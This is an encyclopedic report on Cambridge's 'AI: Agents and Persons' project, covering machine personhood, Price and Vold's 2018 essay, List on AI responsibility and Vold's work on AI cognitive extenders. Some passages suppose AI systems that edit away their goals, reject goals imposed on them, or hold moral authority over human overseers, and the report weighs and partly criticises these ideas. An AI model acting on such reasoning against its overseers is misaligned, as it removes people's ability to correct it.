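# "AI: Agents and Persons" at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2016 to 2020

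## The project's origin, people and partners

"AI: Agents and Persons" was a philosophical research project at the University of Cambridge. It covered what kinds of agent machines could be, whether any of them could be persons, and how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's sense of being persons themselves. It also covered whether an AI that could rewrite its own software would keep its goals. The project was among the first at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016. The philosopher Huw Price led it. Karina Vold, a philosopher of mind and technology who came to Cambridge as a postdoctoral researcher in 2017, is the only other researcher CFI names on the project.

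An agent is something that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals, so companies and states can be agents, as human beings can. A moral agent can also act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. The project uses "person" to mean a being with interests and rights of its own, as opposed to a tool.

Not all philosophers use "person" this way. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) says that agency, self-awareness and theory of mind (roughly, a grasp of what others believe and want) are necessary for personhood, and notes that the law can also treat states and corporations as persons. Unlike Ward's conditions, the project's gloss concerns a being's standing, and leaves open which abilities a being would need to have that standing.

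### The Centre

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million to set up CFI, a centre on the opportunities and dangers of machine intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge (2015), the proposal came out of work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's future such as pandemics, war and new technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the new centre would put CSER's work on high-level AI in a broader context, and gave "different kinds of intelligence" as one of the centre's themes.

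Price wrote in a philosophy of science newsletter piece, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, that the funding was to last ten years. Cambridge led the Centre, with partners at the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) also lists the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, on the Oxford side. The University of Cambridge (2016) scheduled the launch for 19 October 2016, with Stephen Hawking as a speaker.

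Price's launch-month essay, *We need the best of human intelligence* (2016), suggests why a centre with practical aims would spend part of its budget on personhood. Price borrowed an image from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, in which humanity is setting out into space in a fleet of giant ships. The ships must be safe and the passengers housed and fed, but someone also has to work out where the fleet is going. Price thought that most attention in 2016 was going to safety and to near-term effects such as lost jobs, while people remained largely ignorant about which long-run futures were better or worse. Whether some machines will have rights is a question about the long-run future. The essay does not mention the project, so the connection is only thematic.

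The project was on CFI's list from the start. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility to study* (2016), published on 17 October, two days before the launch event, listed projects from the Centre's new website, including "AI: Agents and persons", value alignment (making an AI system's goals reliably match human values), autonomous weapons and kinds of intelligence. CFI planned to begin with seven projects over three years, according to The Long + Short's report on the launch, *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016). Price counted ten in his later newsletter article. Each had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher.

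### From three strands to four

Two documents from CFI describe what the project meant to study, and they do not quite agree.

On 13 January 2017, CFI advertised for a *Research Associate in the study of AI* to work full-time on the project for three years, starting between April and October 2017. It named Price as the project's leader and listed three strands of research: tools or persons, AI and human personhood, and models of agency. CFI wanted a specialist in the philosophy of mind, agency, personal identity, cognitive science or AI, who would also take part in the Centre's wider activities. Applicants had until the end of January to apply.

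The other document is the project's page on the Centre's website, CFI's *Agents and Persons*, which carries no date. It has four strands:

- Models of agency. Companies and nations are familiar agents that are not human beings. What can work on them teach about the range of possible machine agents, and about how those would resemble or differ from human ones?
- Tools or persons? Will AIs always be tools, or will some have interests and rights of their own?
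- AI and human personhood. Supposing that no machine ever becomes more than a tool, how will people's sense of themselves as persons change as machines grow more capable?
- Goal stability in self-improving AI. If an AI could alter its own software, could anyone reliably predict that it would not change its basic goals?

CFI gives more of its reasoning here than in the advertisement. Under "Tools or persons?" it says that tools might be easier to control, but that machines developed as moral agents might be better at looking after human interests, along with their own. A question about the far future could therefore affect safety strategy much sooner. CFI moves from persons to moral agents without comment, although the two ideas differ. A small child, for example, has interests and rights but cannot act on moral reasons. The strand on human personhood covers topics from the future of work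 to the place of agency in a good life.

CFI ties the fourth strand to its separate project on value alignment. A method that gave an AI the right goals would be of little use if the AI later edited them away, so any solution to the alignment problem has to keep those goals stable. CFI also connects the strand with the older philosophical puzzle of whether an agent can predict its own action while still deciding what to do.

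The date when CFI added the goal stability strand is unknown. The simplest reading is that CFI added it after January 2017, since the advertisement mentions only three strands. But CFI may have left one out because the new researcher would not be working on it. The staff list on the page doesn't help date the strand. It describes Vold as a former research fellow, so someone updated it after she left in 2020, but the text above it could be years older.

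Neither document names responsibility as a strand, which is a little surprising given how CFI presented itself at the time. The introduction to an interview with Stephen Cave, the Centre's executive director, included the questions of who is to blame when AIs turn murderous and whether robots should have rights (Armstrong 2017, in *AI*). The question of rights clearly fits within the project, but blame comes in only through the concept of a moral agent, which by definition can bear blame.

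### Price and Vold

Price moved to Cambridge from Sydney in 2011 to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and with Tallinn. The University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Huw Price* lists him as academic director of CSER from 2012 to 2018 and of CFI from 2016 to 2021. For about the first two years of the project, its leader was therefore academic director of both centres and also held a chair. The same curriculum vitae gives his specialities as pragmatism, expressivism, the philosophy of time and the foundations of quantum theory, and includes the ethics of AI in a second list of competences.

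Price retired from the chair in 2020. According to his CFI profile, he stayed on as Academic Director until October 2021 and still chairs the Centre's Strategy Group. He is now an emeritus professor at Bonn.

The full-time work was therefore left to the postdoctoral researcher, who was almost certainly Vold. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study Cambridge submitted to the 2021 round of the United Kingdom's national research assessment, lists her employment as October 2017 to July 2020. The advertised job had to start by October 2017, and CFI names no other postdoctoral researcher on the project. She left a few months before a full three-year term would have ended in autumn 2020.

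Vold had a doctorate in philosophy from McGill University in Montreal. Even she did not spend all her time on the project. She held a fellowship in Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy and, according to the University of Toronto's *Karina Vold*, was also a Digital Charter Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, during the same years. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

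The project has no recorded closing date, though CFI lists it on its archive page, *Completed Projects*. The same page gives March 2020 as the end date for Anna Alexandrova, David Runciman and Stephen John, who led other projects there. Vold left in July 2020 and Price gave up the chair that year, so 2020 is a reasonable guess for when active work on this project ended too.

### Whether the partners took part

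Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley were partners of the Centre, but no CFI document describes them as partners of this project. CFI's job advertisement mentions the three universities only when describing the Centre as a whole, and the project page names only Price and Vold. Price wrote that most CFI projects spanned more than one institution or had other outside partners, so a collaborator elsewhere would have been normal. Still, Price and Vold may have run this project on their own in Cambridge.

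The closest thing to a partner's contribution was a separate project at Imperial. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who led Imperial's part in the Centre, described it to Nancy Mendoza of Imperial's communications office. The project dealt with "the space of possible minds", the idea that human minds are only one kind among many that could exist. Shanahan asked whether human-level AI would widen that space, and what would follow for the rights or personhood of AI. These questions are very close to the "Tools or persons?" strand, but Shanahan named as collaborators Nicky Clayton and Lucy Cheke, who study animal cognition at Cambridge, and did not mention Price or "Agents and Persons".

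Vold worked alongside people from the partner universities. A University of Cambridge staff list for a programme led by Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, includes Vold, Shanahan and Matthew Crosby from Imperial, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik from Berkeley. Ideas may well have travelled between the two groups, but the list is not evidence that anyone else on it took part in Vold's project.

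### The 2021 impact submission

As part of the national research assessment, British universities have to show what their research has changed outside academia. The University of Cambridge's 2021 case study on CFI named seven members of staff and listed seven research outputs. Price and Vold were the only named staff with no output on the list.

Cambridge chose the outputs for their bearing on policy and industry, so their selection is limited evidence about the quality of the project's writing. They deal with such things as the rhetoric of an AI race, the limits of ethical principles, racial bias in how people talk about AI, and a contest that set AI systems tests of animal intelligence. The selection does show that the university did not base its case for the Centre's practical influence on work about agency or personhood. The item in the submission closest to the project's subject is a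 Vatican robotics working group's citation of CFI research on the philosophy of mind and ethics of AI, but Cambridge did not say whose research that was.

According to Cambridge, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee agreed with "Price's suggestion of a governance ..." and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Cambridge presented this as a step towards the government's later Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body for which CFI claimed part of the credit.

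The committee's own report supports this only loosely. The Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* does not name Price in the paragraph that Cambridge cites. It attributes the idea of a commission, modelled on Baroness Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF, to joint evidence from four organisations. One of them was CSER, where Price was academic director, which may be the link Cambridge had in mind. In the next sentence, the committee mentions a similar proposal from the innovation charity Nesta. Price also submitted his own evidence on the long-term future of AI, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, but he did so "in a personal capacity", and the committee did not cite it in that paragraph.

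The committee's recommendation did not come from "Agents and Persons", whatever Price contributed to it. The committee approved its report on 13 September 2016, a month before CFI opened and more than a year before Vold arrived.

Publications need the same care, because both members of the project had other roles in Cambridge and other CFI researchers wrote on neighbouring questions. This report attributes a work to the project only where a source links it to "Agents and Persons" by name. It treats anything else that Price or Vold wrote between 2016 and 2020 as work by the project's members, even if the subject fits one of the project's strands. It treats papers and events from elsewhere in CFI as related work at the Centre. These distinctions matter most for the 2018 essay that Price and Vold wrote together, Vold's papers on AI and the human mind, and a series of workshops on decision theory,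 which CFI lists separately from the project on Price's profile.

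## Whether machines could be moral agents or persons

In its "Tools or persons?" strand, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared machines as tools, which are easier to control, with machines as moral agents, which might take better care of people. A tool has no reason of its own to resist a malicious or foolish user. A moral agent could refuse a cruel order, but it could also misjudge a sensible order and refuse it, and any interests of its own could conflict with people's.

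### Price and Vold's essay

Price and Vold took up the question in a short essay for general readers, which the University of Cambridge put online in February 2018 as "Living with artificial intelligence". CFI lists it as *Living with AI* (2018). In its note on the authors, the university gives the theme they were working on as "Agents and persons", which links the essay to the project.

Price and Vold wrote that AI might match people at every kind of task by mid-century, and they saw little reason for progress to stop there. Human brains run on slow chemistry and about as much power as a light bulb, and they have to fit through a birth canal. Machines escape many of those limits. The more work people hand to such machines, the more damage a badly specified goal can do. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. They argued that powerful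 AI therefore needs goals that reliably match human values.

People do not always act on their values, though. They do terrible things to one another and to other animals, and fall well short of the standards they would want a machine to meet. Price and Vold stress tribalism in particular, because people easily ignore the suffering of strangers. A superintelligent machine with that habit would endanger everyone outside its tribe, and even its own tribe could not trust it once it had learned that some suffering does not matter.

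Price and Vold conclude that safe machines would have to be morally as well as intellectually superhuman. In their view, general intelligence and moral reasoning must come together, and whoever gives machines the intelligence will "need to give them moral authority, too". They call this a radical end to human exceptionalism.

They were hopeful that such machines would at least be clever enough for the job. But Ward mentions Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If Bostrom is right, greater intelligence will help a machine act morally only if acting morally is already one of its goals.

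Price and Vold saw a difficulty here, which they called the "getting started" problem. People would have to tell the machines what to look for, precisely enough to be confident of the result, even though they are confused about their own ideals and divided between communities. This is somewhat circular, because people who are themselves tribal have to direct the machines toward something less tribal. But the task may be possible, though hard, since parents sometimes raise children who are fairer than they are.

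If it succeeds, people might give up some of their autonomy by living under such moral guides, which is the "destination" problem. The machines would probably discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold point out that losing a freedom to behave badly can be progress, as with slavery, child labour in factories and smoking in restaurants. They still doubt that people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well placed that nobody notices them.

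The zoo differs from their examples of progress, the bans on slavery and child labour, because people argued for those bans, passed them, and could see them afterwards. The zoo's residents might not know that anyone had made a decision. So the problem may have more to do with who decides, and how openly, than with how many options people lose.

Price and Vold thought that both problems already existed on a small scale. An AI that allocated resources in a health system might be fairer and more efficient than people, which would benefit patients and taxpayers. But someone would have to specify its goals correctly, for instance so that it did not discriminate, and senior doctors would lose some discretion.

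The example illustrates the two problems well, but it lends little support to the essay's conclusion. A printed table of points for ranking patients would also need careful design and take discretion away from doctors, but the moral authority would belong to the health service that adopted it, not to the table.

### Would a well-behaved tool be enough?

The main argument has the same gap. Price and Vold give good reasons to want machines that behave better than people do, but these don't show that such machines would have moral authority, which is a standing to decide for others or a claim on their deference. A speed limiter keeps a lorry within the law more reliably than many drivers would, but the authority belongs to whoever set the limit. Perhaps a superintelligent machine could also be a tool that behaves very well without having moral authority.

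The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people needed AI only as a tool. In June 2019 he gave CFI's annual Margaret Boden Lecture, on whether AI researchers should aim for smart machines or "artificial colleagues". The abstract, in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2019* (2019), mentions keeping clear distinctions between tools, tool-makers and tool-users. On the same day Dennett recorded a conversation with the CFI philosopher Henry Shevlin for the Centre's podcast. In Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett* (2019), he argued that people can control smart tools but not artificial colleagues, so he wanted political and legal measures to stop anyone from developing human-level AI. People would then remain responsible for the good or harm they did with their tools. He later told Tufts Now (2020) that artificial colleagues would be as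 autonomous as people, and that people are very dangerous.

Dennett shares Price and Vold's low opinion of human conduct but draws the opposite lesson from it. They argue against making powerful machines modelled on humans, whereas he concludes that we should not build anything else with human freedom. His plan does not remove their worry, because a perfectly controllable tool still reflects the faults of whoever controls it.

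Designers could build limits into the tool so that it refused certain uses. This works only if someone can write the limits in advance. The philosopher Christian List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* why this often fails. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting a child and swerving, which would damage a parked car's mirror or mildly injure its own passengers. Such situations vary too much for anyone to write complete instructions, so List thinks the car has to assess them itself, which takes a form of moral reasoning. An AI with much wider powers would face many more such situations.

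A plain tool would therefore probably not be enough for open-ended work. But moral judgement does not bring moral authority. Machines could weigh right and wrong and object while people keep the final say, much as junior doctors make moral decisions all day but senior doctors can overrule them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has chosen roughly this arrangement. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), it explains to its models why they should act in certain ways. When aims conflict, though, it generally wants them to put preserving appropriate human oversight ahead of their wider ethical judgement, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

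Price and Vold could answer that tribal, fallible people are the least suited to have the final say. If a machine were morally better than its overseers, their interventions would tend to make things worse. The reply has some force, but it depends on people knowing that the machine is better, and the getting started problem gives them reason to doubt that they would know. For now, the argument supports machines with good moral judgement that people can correct, but it does not support giving those machines authority.

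### Companies and states as models

List came to AI from the study of group agents. The project proposed a similar approach in its "Models of agency" strand, starting with companies and nations and moving on to possible machines, although Price and Vold's essay does not use the comparison. List presented his work in September 2017 at a workshop on "Artificial Agency and Collective Intelligence" at Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college. No source connects the workshop or the paper with the project, so List's work is best treated as independent work on the same question.

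For List, an agent has something like beliefs and something like goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as such an agent, and some scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if the best explanations of a firm's behavior must treat it as an agent, people have a provisional reason to believe that its agency is real. Some AI systems pass this test, but the pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing. List also suggests that group agents, such as firms, are a special case of AI, with people in place of electronic hardware.

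The comparison is most useful for thinking about blame. List borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit: the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet no individual bore legal responsibility on anything like the scale of the disaster. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. One remedy is to hold the company responsible as well as its staff, by targeting its assets or its licence to operate.

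Autonomous AI could open the same kind of gap. It might do something for which a human being would deserve blame, even if its designers, owners and operators all took reasonable care. List compares the objection that people make AI, and so must always be responsible for what it does, to blaming parents for what their adult children do. People are responsible for an AI system's conduct to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed it, and their shares need not add up to full responsibility.

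A gap in responsibility does not show that a machine can fill it. A hurricane can do enormous damage without being to blame for any of it. List therefore sets conditions that anything must meet before others can hold it responsible:

- Moral agency. It can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge. It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
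- Control. It can choose between its options.

Many animals act on goals but fail the first condition. List thinks some companies meet all the conditions, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and because outsiders can give them moral reasons and get reasons back. He sees nothing in electronic hardware that would stop a machine from meeting them too, though he does not say that any existing machine does.

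The analogy is weakest here. A company can respond to moral reasons because it has people in it who can. One of the paper's reviewers made this objection, and List replied that the capacity has to exist at the level of the company, however the company achieves it. That is a fair answer to someone who says that machines could never be moral agents. But it gives an engineer very little help, because a company gets its moral understanding from its staff, and a machine has no staff.

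List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings such as medicine, finance and war only if structures ensure that the system, or at least its legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. Assets or insurance would cover fines and compensation. Where responsible machines are unrealistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault.

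The clause about legal representatives makes the proposal much easier to meet. A company that found moral machines too difficult to build could accept liability and keep using a tool. Victims would get compensation, but the choice between tools and moral agents would remain open. However, List says that society should decide whether systems without "at least a modicum of moral agency" should make high-stakes decisions at all.

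He also describes two ways to build moral machines. Engineers can program moral constraints directly, which makes the system's behaviour easier to verify in advance, but moral philosophers know how hard it is to write morality down as rules. Or they can train the system on many moral decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to check. This second approach also raises Price and Vold's worry again, since the examples would come from the same people whose conduct falls short.

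List treated rights as a separate matter. A university can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it do useful work for people, even if it does not matter for its own sake. AI systems could become legal persons on the same terms, if that served the interests of those who do matter for their own sake. He suspected that it would not while the systems had only limited autonomy.

List argues that an entity can matter for its own sake only if it is conscious or has the potential for consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that entity. He relies on neuroscience that links consciousness to highly integrated information processing with massive feedback, like that in the mammalian cortex. He sees nothing like it in companies or conventional computers. He does not rule it out for future AI with a more brain-like design, but calls the prospect very hypothetical.

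If List is right, a machine could be a responsible moral agent without having any interests that people ought to respect. CFI's description of the strand did not separate these two ideas. Such a machine might still pursue goals that conflict with people's goals, so the problem of control would remain.

### Other events in Cambridge

Other people at CFI also worked on agency and personhood. The Centre's first politics workshop, on 20 March 2017, covered the history of ideas about AI and agency and included the paper *Cold War ideas of global agency* (2017). In *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), the politics professor David Runciman presented the comparison with group agents at a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also chaired part of an undated workshop for which the Centre listed a paper on "Electronic Personhood and Robotic Agency".

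In January 2018 CFI joined CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, for a panel on stories about AI. Kanta Dihal, a CFI researcher, gave a talk that Singler (2018) lists as "Personhood" in *AI Narratives Cambridge Interdisciplinary Performance Network Panel*. According to CRASSH (2018), the talk was about the robots Sophia and Pepper, and began by observing that people have treated cars, computers and the Berlin Wall as persons while denying personhood to some human beings. "Agents and Persons" is not named as the organiser of any of these events.

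### Later work on AI personhood

Philosophers and AI researchers have since tried to define machine personhood more precisely. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward divides self-awareness, one of the three conditions for personhood, into parts that researchers could test: knowing facts about oneself, knowing one's own situation, introspecting, and reflecting on one's goals in a way that could change them. By early 2025, language models had shown some ability in the first three, but Ward knew of no test for the fourth and judged the overall evidence inconclusive.

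Ward's account also makes tools look less safe. If a useful AI turned out to be a person, keeping it under control might be wrong. It might also be dangerous, since a system that can reflect on its goals could have reason to reject goals that people forced on it. In CFI's trade-off, designers choose between tools and moral agents, but a company could set out to build a tool and end up with something closer to a moral agent.

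Ward's conditions don't include consciousness, so a machine could meet them and still fail List's test for mattering in its own right. In *On AI Personhood Without Sentience*, a talk on political philosophy, the speakers go further and argue that AI agents with no feelings could count as persons under John Rawls's political conception of the person.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the search for conditions for personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because it is useful, and they think a society can confer some of these without the others. The law has already given rights or responsibilities to things without requiring anyone to believe they were conscious. Courts applying maritime law can arrest and sell a ship to pay for the harm it causes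 when its owner is out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place in the life of the local Māori people.

The ship is their model for an AI that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. If the AI then does harm, a court could seize its money or shut down its software. List would probably call this a liability arrangement, since a ship cannot make moral judgements. The arrangement also needs a definite target, and Ward points out that exact copies of an AI can run at the same time. A court that shut down one copy might leave the others running.

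Making personhood depend on usefulness raises a deeper worry. Slave-owning societies found it useful to deny that some people were persons, and they were wrong. Leibo and colleagues say that societies learned the language of dignity from the painful experience of treating people as mere means. That explains why the language is valuable to human beings, but it gives little guidance about a new kind of being that might suffer without anyone finding it useful to notice.

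If communities decide who counts as a person, it matters how ordinary people see AI. CFI has moved in this direction. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Cambridge Digital Minds* announces a new initiative at the Centre, led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, on the social, ethical and governance questions that AI systems with minds would raise. *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)*, the University of Cambridge's advertisement for a two-year post from May 2026, lists the research questions, including how laypeople perceive AI consciousness, what leads people to attribute moral status to AI, and whether the answers differ between cultures. The project examined whether machines could be persons, whereas this research examines when people will think they are. Experiments can answer the newer question but would not settle the older one, because a machine could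 seem conscious to almost everyone without being so.

AI companies now have to take a position too. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, to apply only in extreme cases. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, holds that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026) that Suleyman had since called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

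Suleyman could be right about control even if he is wrong about consciousness. But his argument about control concerns what companies teach their models, whereas Anthropic's ban concerns what users do to them. A company could defend such a ban without any view about machine minds. Kant thought that people should treat animals well because cruelty to them makes people crueller to one another, and Leibo and colleagues think that similar reasoning could apply to AI. Ward sees an opposing risk to control, that harsh treatment could give a reflective system reasons to turn against its goals. Which risk is greater is partly an empirical question, and researchers could begin to study it by training otherwise similar models with and without the idea that their welfare matters.

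## What AI does to human agency and autonomy

Most people will encounter AI as a tool, whatever philosophers decide about machine personhood. At Cambridge, Vold wrote several papers on how such tools affect their users, and these papers fit the strand on "AI and human personhood".

None of the three papers discussed here names the project. Each acknowledges CFI and the same Leverhulme Trust grant, and the Centre's entry for Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019) gives no project either. The papers may fit better under two other CFI projects, "Augmented Intelligence" and its companion "The Ethics of Augmentation", which both have a strand called "Cognitive extension". On 11 April 2019 Vold gave a public lecture at Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge, *The Ethical Implications of Humans Cognitively Extended by AI*. The announcement mentioned augmented intelligence and the ethics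 of augmentation among her recent interests, but not "Agents and Persons". She was also already working on the subject when she came to CFI, since the University of Toronto lists a 2015 paper of hers on extended consciousness.

### The extended mind

Vold's work starts from the extended mind thesis, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 claim that things outside the brain can be part of a person's mind. Vold and Hernández-Orallo retell their example in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers where it is and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook. The notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that it is part of his mind.

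Under their parity principle, if people would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, they should also count it as thinking when it happens outside the head. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it without hesitation.

The thesis is that pen and paper can be part of a mathematician's thinking, not just an aid to it, so taking Otto's notebook would be more like injuring him than robbing him. Vold explored the legal implications for smartphones in an essay for the online magazine Aeon, which Nautilus' *Dear iPhone—It Was Just Physical, and Now It's Over* picked up. She was a winner of the American Philosophical Association's 2019 public philosophy contest for an Aeon article, probably the same one.

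The main objection, which the show notes to Lystn.fm's *Vold on How We Can Extend Our Minds With AI* mention, is called the "coupling-constitution fallacy". A thing can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. A tomato plant may depend on a greenhouse, but the greenhouse is not part of the plant. Likewise, Otto may depend on his notebook while all his thinking goes on in his head.

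Clark and Chalmers can answer that their argument rests on what the notebook does, not merely on Otto's dependence on it. Some critics reply that human memory has many features no notebook shares. Others say the three conditions are so loose that a whole library could become part of a reader's mind. Parity also fits AI poorly, because much of what makes AI useful has no equivalent in any brain.

Vold and Hernández-Orallo therefore favour a later version of the argument, in which the tool can do something quite different from the brain as long as the two are well integrated and produce the thinking together. Integration depends on things like how reliable the tool is, how much the person trusts it and how closely it fits that person, and each of these comes in degrees.

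This rules out the library, but a critic could still say that, however closely the AI is integrated, the result is a person with a very good tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* suggests more modestly that AI lets people behave as if they had become more intelligent. The dispute remains open, but most of Vold's practical concerns depend only on how much people come to rely on the tool.

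### AI extenders

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at Valencia who also worked at CFI, applied the thesis to AI with Vold. They define a cognitive extender as something outside a person that is coupled with their thinking and improves it, and whose removal leaves them thinking no better than before they had it, and possibly worse. An AI extender is a cognitive extender whose abilities come from AI.

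They distinguish three ways of using AI, and translation illustrates all of them:

- Externalising. Someone gives a novel to a translation program and takes back the finished text.
- Internalising. Someone studies the program's translations, learns from them and can then manage without it.
- Extending. Someone with a little of the language works through the text with the program, leaves it the easy passages and corrects its mistakes. Together they translate better than either could alone.

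An autonomous system completes a task by itself, while an extender contributes to a task that a person is still doing, so the difference lies partly in how people use the system. Hernández-Orallo and Vold list fourteen abilities that AI could extend, including memory, navigation, reading other people's emotions and judging one's own limits. Unlike a notebook, an AI extender can learn about its user and adapt.

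Several of the harms follow from that closeness. People tend to avoid mental effort, so they may lose skills they no longer use and be in danger if the device fails. A system that models someone well enough to help them can also manipulate them. Responsibility may become less clear, because manufacturers can pass it to the user, as software licences often do. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies could exploit this where the law forbids an autonomous system, by having a person do little more than carry out the system's suggestions. They think rules covering only autonomous systems, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, would still allow this.

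Vold could also be enthusiastic about AI. According to Digital Leadership Forum's *Using AI To Extend Human Cognitive Capabilities with Dr Karina Vold* (2019), she told an audience that handing memory and logical reasoning to machines would free people for more creative work. She also recommended handing over some decisions, because human judgement is full of biases that people don't notice. But in her own paper's terms, handing over a whole decision externalises it and leaves the person's judgement no better than before.

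### When the maker changes the device

Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Helen, who is 80 and has Alzheimer's disease. She used to manage with labels and other cues around her home. Now she wears augmented reality glasses that name objects, warn her of hazards, recognise her family and friends, keep her diary and guide her outdoors.

Even labels can help people live on their own. Vold and Hernández-Orallo cite a group of Alzheimer's patients who were living alone in a city and coping, although they had scored so badly on standard tests that their doctors expected to move them into full-time care. When doctors visited, they found homes full of notes, open cabinets and family photographs labelled with names.

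If the company that makes Helen's glasses withdraws them, she loses her diary, her routes and her visitors' names on the same day. If she took the labels down years ago, she is worse off than before she got the glasses.

After an update, the glasses might begin to steer Helen towards a shop that paid the company, or confuse two bottles of pills. She might have no way to notice, because she relies on the glasses for the abilities she would need to check them. If she took the wrong pills, it would be unfair to blame her, but the company might point to a licence she had accepted.

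Something similar has happened to users of a commercial memory aid. Limitless sold a pendant that records and summarises conversations, but stopped selling it to new customers when Meta bought the company, according to TechInformed's *Meta acquires Limitless, pendant users moved to free unlimited plan*. Users of Rewind, an older Limitless product that kept a searchable record of what passed through their screens and speakers, got two weeks' notice that it would close, according to 9to5Mac's *Rewind Mac app shutting down following Meta's acquisition of Limitless*. BetaNews' *Meta has acquired Limitless, a startup that produces AI-powered wearables* reports that pendant owners had to accept new terms to continue, and that customers could export their data. Exporting data would preserve Helen's records but would not help her identify a visitor at the door.

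Vold and Hernández-Orallo say that makers should have to get users' informed consent before they update an extender, discontinue it or look at its data. They add that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, changing the device is like changing the brain. Consent is a good default, but it is difficult to require in every case. Helen's illness may leave her unable to give it, a security flaw may need fixing at once, and a bankrupt company cannot keep its servers running just because one customer objects. Long notice and a planned move to another supplier might protect her better.

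Hernández-Orallo and Vold also recommend that people be able to remove an extender without being disabled. This fits poorly with their definition, since removing an extender always takes away its benefit. A more realistic aim is for Helen to lose only that benefit, which may mean leaving some labels up. They also want certifiers to test what happens when an extender changes or stops, which seems the most useful of their proposals.

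Helen's dependence is enough to justify all these protections, whether or not the glasses are part of her mind. That question would matter more to a court deciding whether the company had broken a contract or injured a person.

### Autonomy without independence

In *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020), Vold and three colleagues in design and psychology, including Calvo and Peters, hold that people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing because it fits their goals and values. They take this from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation and wellbeing. On this view, Helen's dependence does not by itself make her less autonomous, because people can depend on others willingly. Pressure to be independent can even reduce their autonomy. Pressure can also come from within, as when someone keeps checking social media for fear of missing out. Deception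 undermines autonomy as well.

A technology can support autonomy in one respect and damage it in another, so Calvo and colleagues examine six levels, which they call spheres. They apply them to YouTube:

- Adoption. Most viewers start using YouTube because they want to, but people who publish videos may feel they have to be there because it dominates the market.
- Interface. Viewers can jump back ten seconds, but the next video plays automatically unless they turn that setting off.
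- Tasks. Searching gives viewers an enormous choice, while misleading headlines draw them to videos they did not intend to watch.
- Behaviour. A student opens a lecture, notices a recommended video and forgets about studying.
- Life. One person earns a living on YouTube or takes up yoga, and another finds it hard to stop watching.
- Society. People can find others like themselves and organise, but false information spreads quickly and can affect politics for everyone.

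Calvo and colleagues discuss the future of work as part of their discussion of tasks. They expect AI to replace particular tasks more easily than whole jobs. Software that reads printed text, for example, makes an accountant faster and more accurate but may leave a data entry clerk with nothing to do. They say little more about work, although the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had named the future of work as one of the strand's short-term questions.

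People who feel free but are not pose a problem for Calvo and colleagues' account of autonomy. They describe a viewer who likes one slightly bigoted video and is then shown more extreme ones, until a marginal opinion seems to be what everybody thinks. The viewer may feel completely autonomous, even though the selection of videos has misled them about the world. Calvo and colleagues offer this as an illustration and give no figures on how often it happens.

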